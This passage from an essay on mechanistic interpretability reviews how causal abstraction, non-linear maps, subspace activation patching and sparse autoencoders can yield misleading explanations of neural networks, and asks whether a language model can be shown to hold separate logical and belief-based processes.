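|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms fit the values of *u* and *v* on every input. The evidence for the first is that *u* is at least 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, and *v* is 0 exactly when both inputs are 1. The evidence for the second is that *u* is 2 exactly when only *A* is 1, and *v* is 2 exactly when only *B* is 1.

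Swapping activations shows that neither algorithm fully describes this network, although each predicts its normal behaviour perfectly. If we run the network with both inputs at 0 but copy in *v* = 2 from the run where only *B* is 1, the first algorithm predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.5. The algorithms disagree about six of the 12 ways to combine *u* from one input with *v* from another, and the output is exactly 0.5 in all six. In the other six, the output is closest to the answer that both algorithms predict.

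Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR. They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as an average of 535.8 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

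They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry them out. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. Unlike in the invented network above, the interventions did not show that either algorithm was incomplete.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

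These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may carry out the same operation in two places. The 45,543 interpretations also only had to match the network's activations, which is a weaker test than predicting the effects of swaps. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. When the researchers trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. Language models learn far more than four tasks, but they also have far more components in which to find an explanation.

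Choosing the simplest explanation might not help much. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise adequate explanation. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't settle whether the network has two processes, because the competing explanations may differ on that point.

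A better reply is to test the competing explanations where their predictions differ. Researchers could choose swaps for which a two-process account and a single-process account predict different answers, publish those predictions, and then run the experiment. Publishing first would stop them from adjusting either account to fit the results. If the answers fell halfway between the predictions, as in the invented XOR network, both accounts would need revision. If two accounts agreed about every possible intervention, it's unclear what further fact about the network could make one of them right.

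### When the mapping does the work

Researchers testing causal abstraction usually match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables with linear maps such as rotations, but the theory allows much more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the maps are unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the same task.

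The most important assumptions in their proof are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for any given answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. Under the first assumption, the activations contain enough information to identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from them, whether or not the network computes it. After the experimenter swaps a variable, the map has to convert the result back into an activation. The second assumption guarantees that some activation leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map can output that one.

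For example, such a map could make the invented single-score machine appear to switch between logic and belief, if the machine's activations met these assumptions. The switch would be in the map, and the machine would only have to turn the activations it received into answers.

Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can do this in practice, not only in theory. They used sentences like "Anna and Tom were in the garden. Tom handed a flower to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the object was named first or second. They tried to map this algorithm onto Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

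Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% with a flexible non-linear map, even in untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Scores from a linear map rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

Using only linear maps would be justified if networks represented the relevant concepts linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways. A linear map might therefore miss a real mechanism, while a more flexible map might appear to reveal one that the network doesn't have. In the paper's results, even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that these maps had also learned some of the task. The researchers lean towards the linear interpretation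 for this task but say that they can't formally justify it.

Testing on new inputs gives some protection. The flexible map performed poorly when its training and test sentences had no names in common. Fitting the same kind of map to a version of the network with random weights is another safeguard. A score of 95% on the trained network would be impressive if the random network scored 55%, but worthless as evidence if the random network also scored 95%.

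### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Linear methods can still find a mechanism where the network has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

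Suppose an experimenter runs this network on 1 and on 5, giving activations of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The experimenter then copies the second activation into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

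Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They searched the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for this task, for a direction that represents the order of the names. They also searched the residual stream after that layer, which does carry that information. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the model then preferred the wrong name on average.

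| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole block's activations had a small opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results, as expected if the direction carried the information.

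This illusion can easily arise in feed-forward blocks. This block has 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal space have no effect on its output.

Testing on new inputs doesn't solve this problem. Makelov and colleagues found the directions using one set of names, objects, places and sentence templates and tested them on another, and the misleading direction still worked. A random baseline was more revealing, because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

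Agreement between methods also helped to identify the genuine direction. The researchers calculated which direction in the residual stream most affected the later attention heads that choose a name. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction they found by optimising the patch, even though the two methods use different information. Such agreement is less convincing when the methods share an assumption. Probes, steering and rotations could all identify the same direction for deliberation and still miss a process that the network represents non-linearly.

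The same illusion affects research on how models store facts. In GPT-2 XL, patches in blocks that normally had little effect could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues argue that this explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of patching reply that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a good reason to keep using patching to control models, but a successful patch would still be weak evidence that a model contains a separate process for deliberation.

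### Sensible features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders need a random baseline too. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to predict which words in other examples would activate the feature. Accurate predictions gave the feature a high interpretability score.

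In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was smaller in larger models. Scores fell to about chance, as they should, when the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

The features help explain the high scores from random networks. One was active on the word "papers", and others on "small" and "tasks". Random layers seem to preserve enough of the differences between the tokens' starting vectors for an autoencoder to find them. These features are easy to describe but show nothing about what a network has learned.

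In later layers, features from trained models tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, while features from random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score is not enough evidence that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained model, but they don't claim that autoencoders never do.

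Researchers looking for deliberation might label a feature that is active on the word "Wait" as "rechecking a result", but a random network could also have a feature for "Wait". A better candidate for a deliberative feature would respond, across many different wordings, to errors that the model later corrects. It would have no counterpart in a random network, and suppressing it would reduce the number of corrections.

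### Is there a short explanation to find?

Even if all these checks worked, researchers might still lack a satisfying explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network may have no compact description that people can understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but what it learns is stored in millions of weights.

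Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. A few rules capture only part of what a good Go player needs, and the many remaining rules still matter. Everyday knowledge is similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but no general principle implies all these facts. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broad human-like abilities to be even harder to summarise than one that plays Go.

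Some networks do become simpler as they learn. In grokking, a network that has seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network's internal complexity typically falls when this happens. This shows that training can replace a long list of examples with something more compact. That may not be possible for everything a language model knows, since there may be no compact rule about balloons to discover.

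Another reply is to explain the network at a coarser level, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network with 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state. But that network is linear and has unusually simple connections. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison with a gas fails for complicated abilities, because atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and have a long history.

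Their argument is strongest against the idea that a short description could replace the network and perform just as well. A dual-process explanation doesn't have to do that. The "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic briefly explains a complicated mechanism without listing every rule or predicting exactly which sums the model will get wrong. Similarly, an account of what determines whether a model's answer follows logic or belief could be short, even if a full description of its knowledge of whales, dogs and cigarettes would be long.

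Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns, through its architecture, its training objective and the rule that changes its weights. This approach could explain some intuitive errors even if researchers never find the parts of the network responsible. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data lead models to confuse validity with plausibility. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text with many more valid arguments for absurd conclusions. If the second model showed much less belief bias on new forms of syllogism, that would be good evidence that the training data contribute to the bias, but it would not show whether either model contained two processes.
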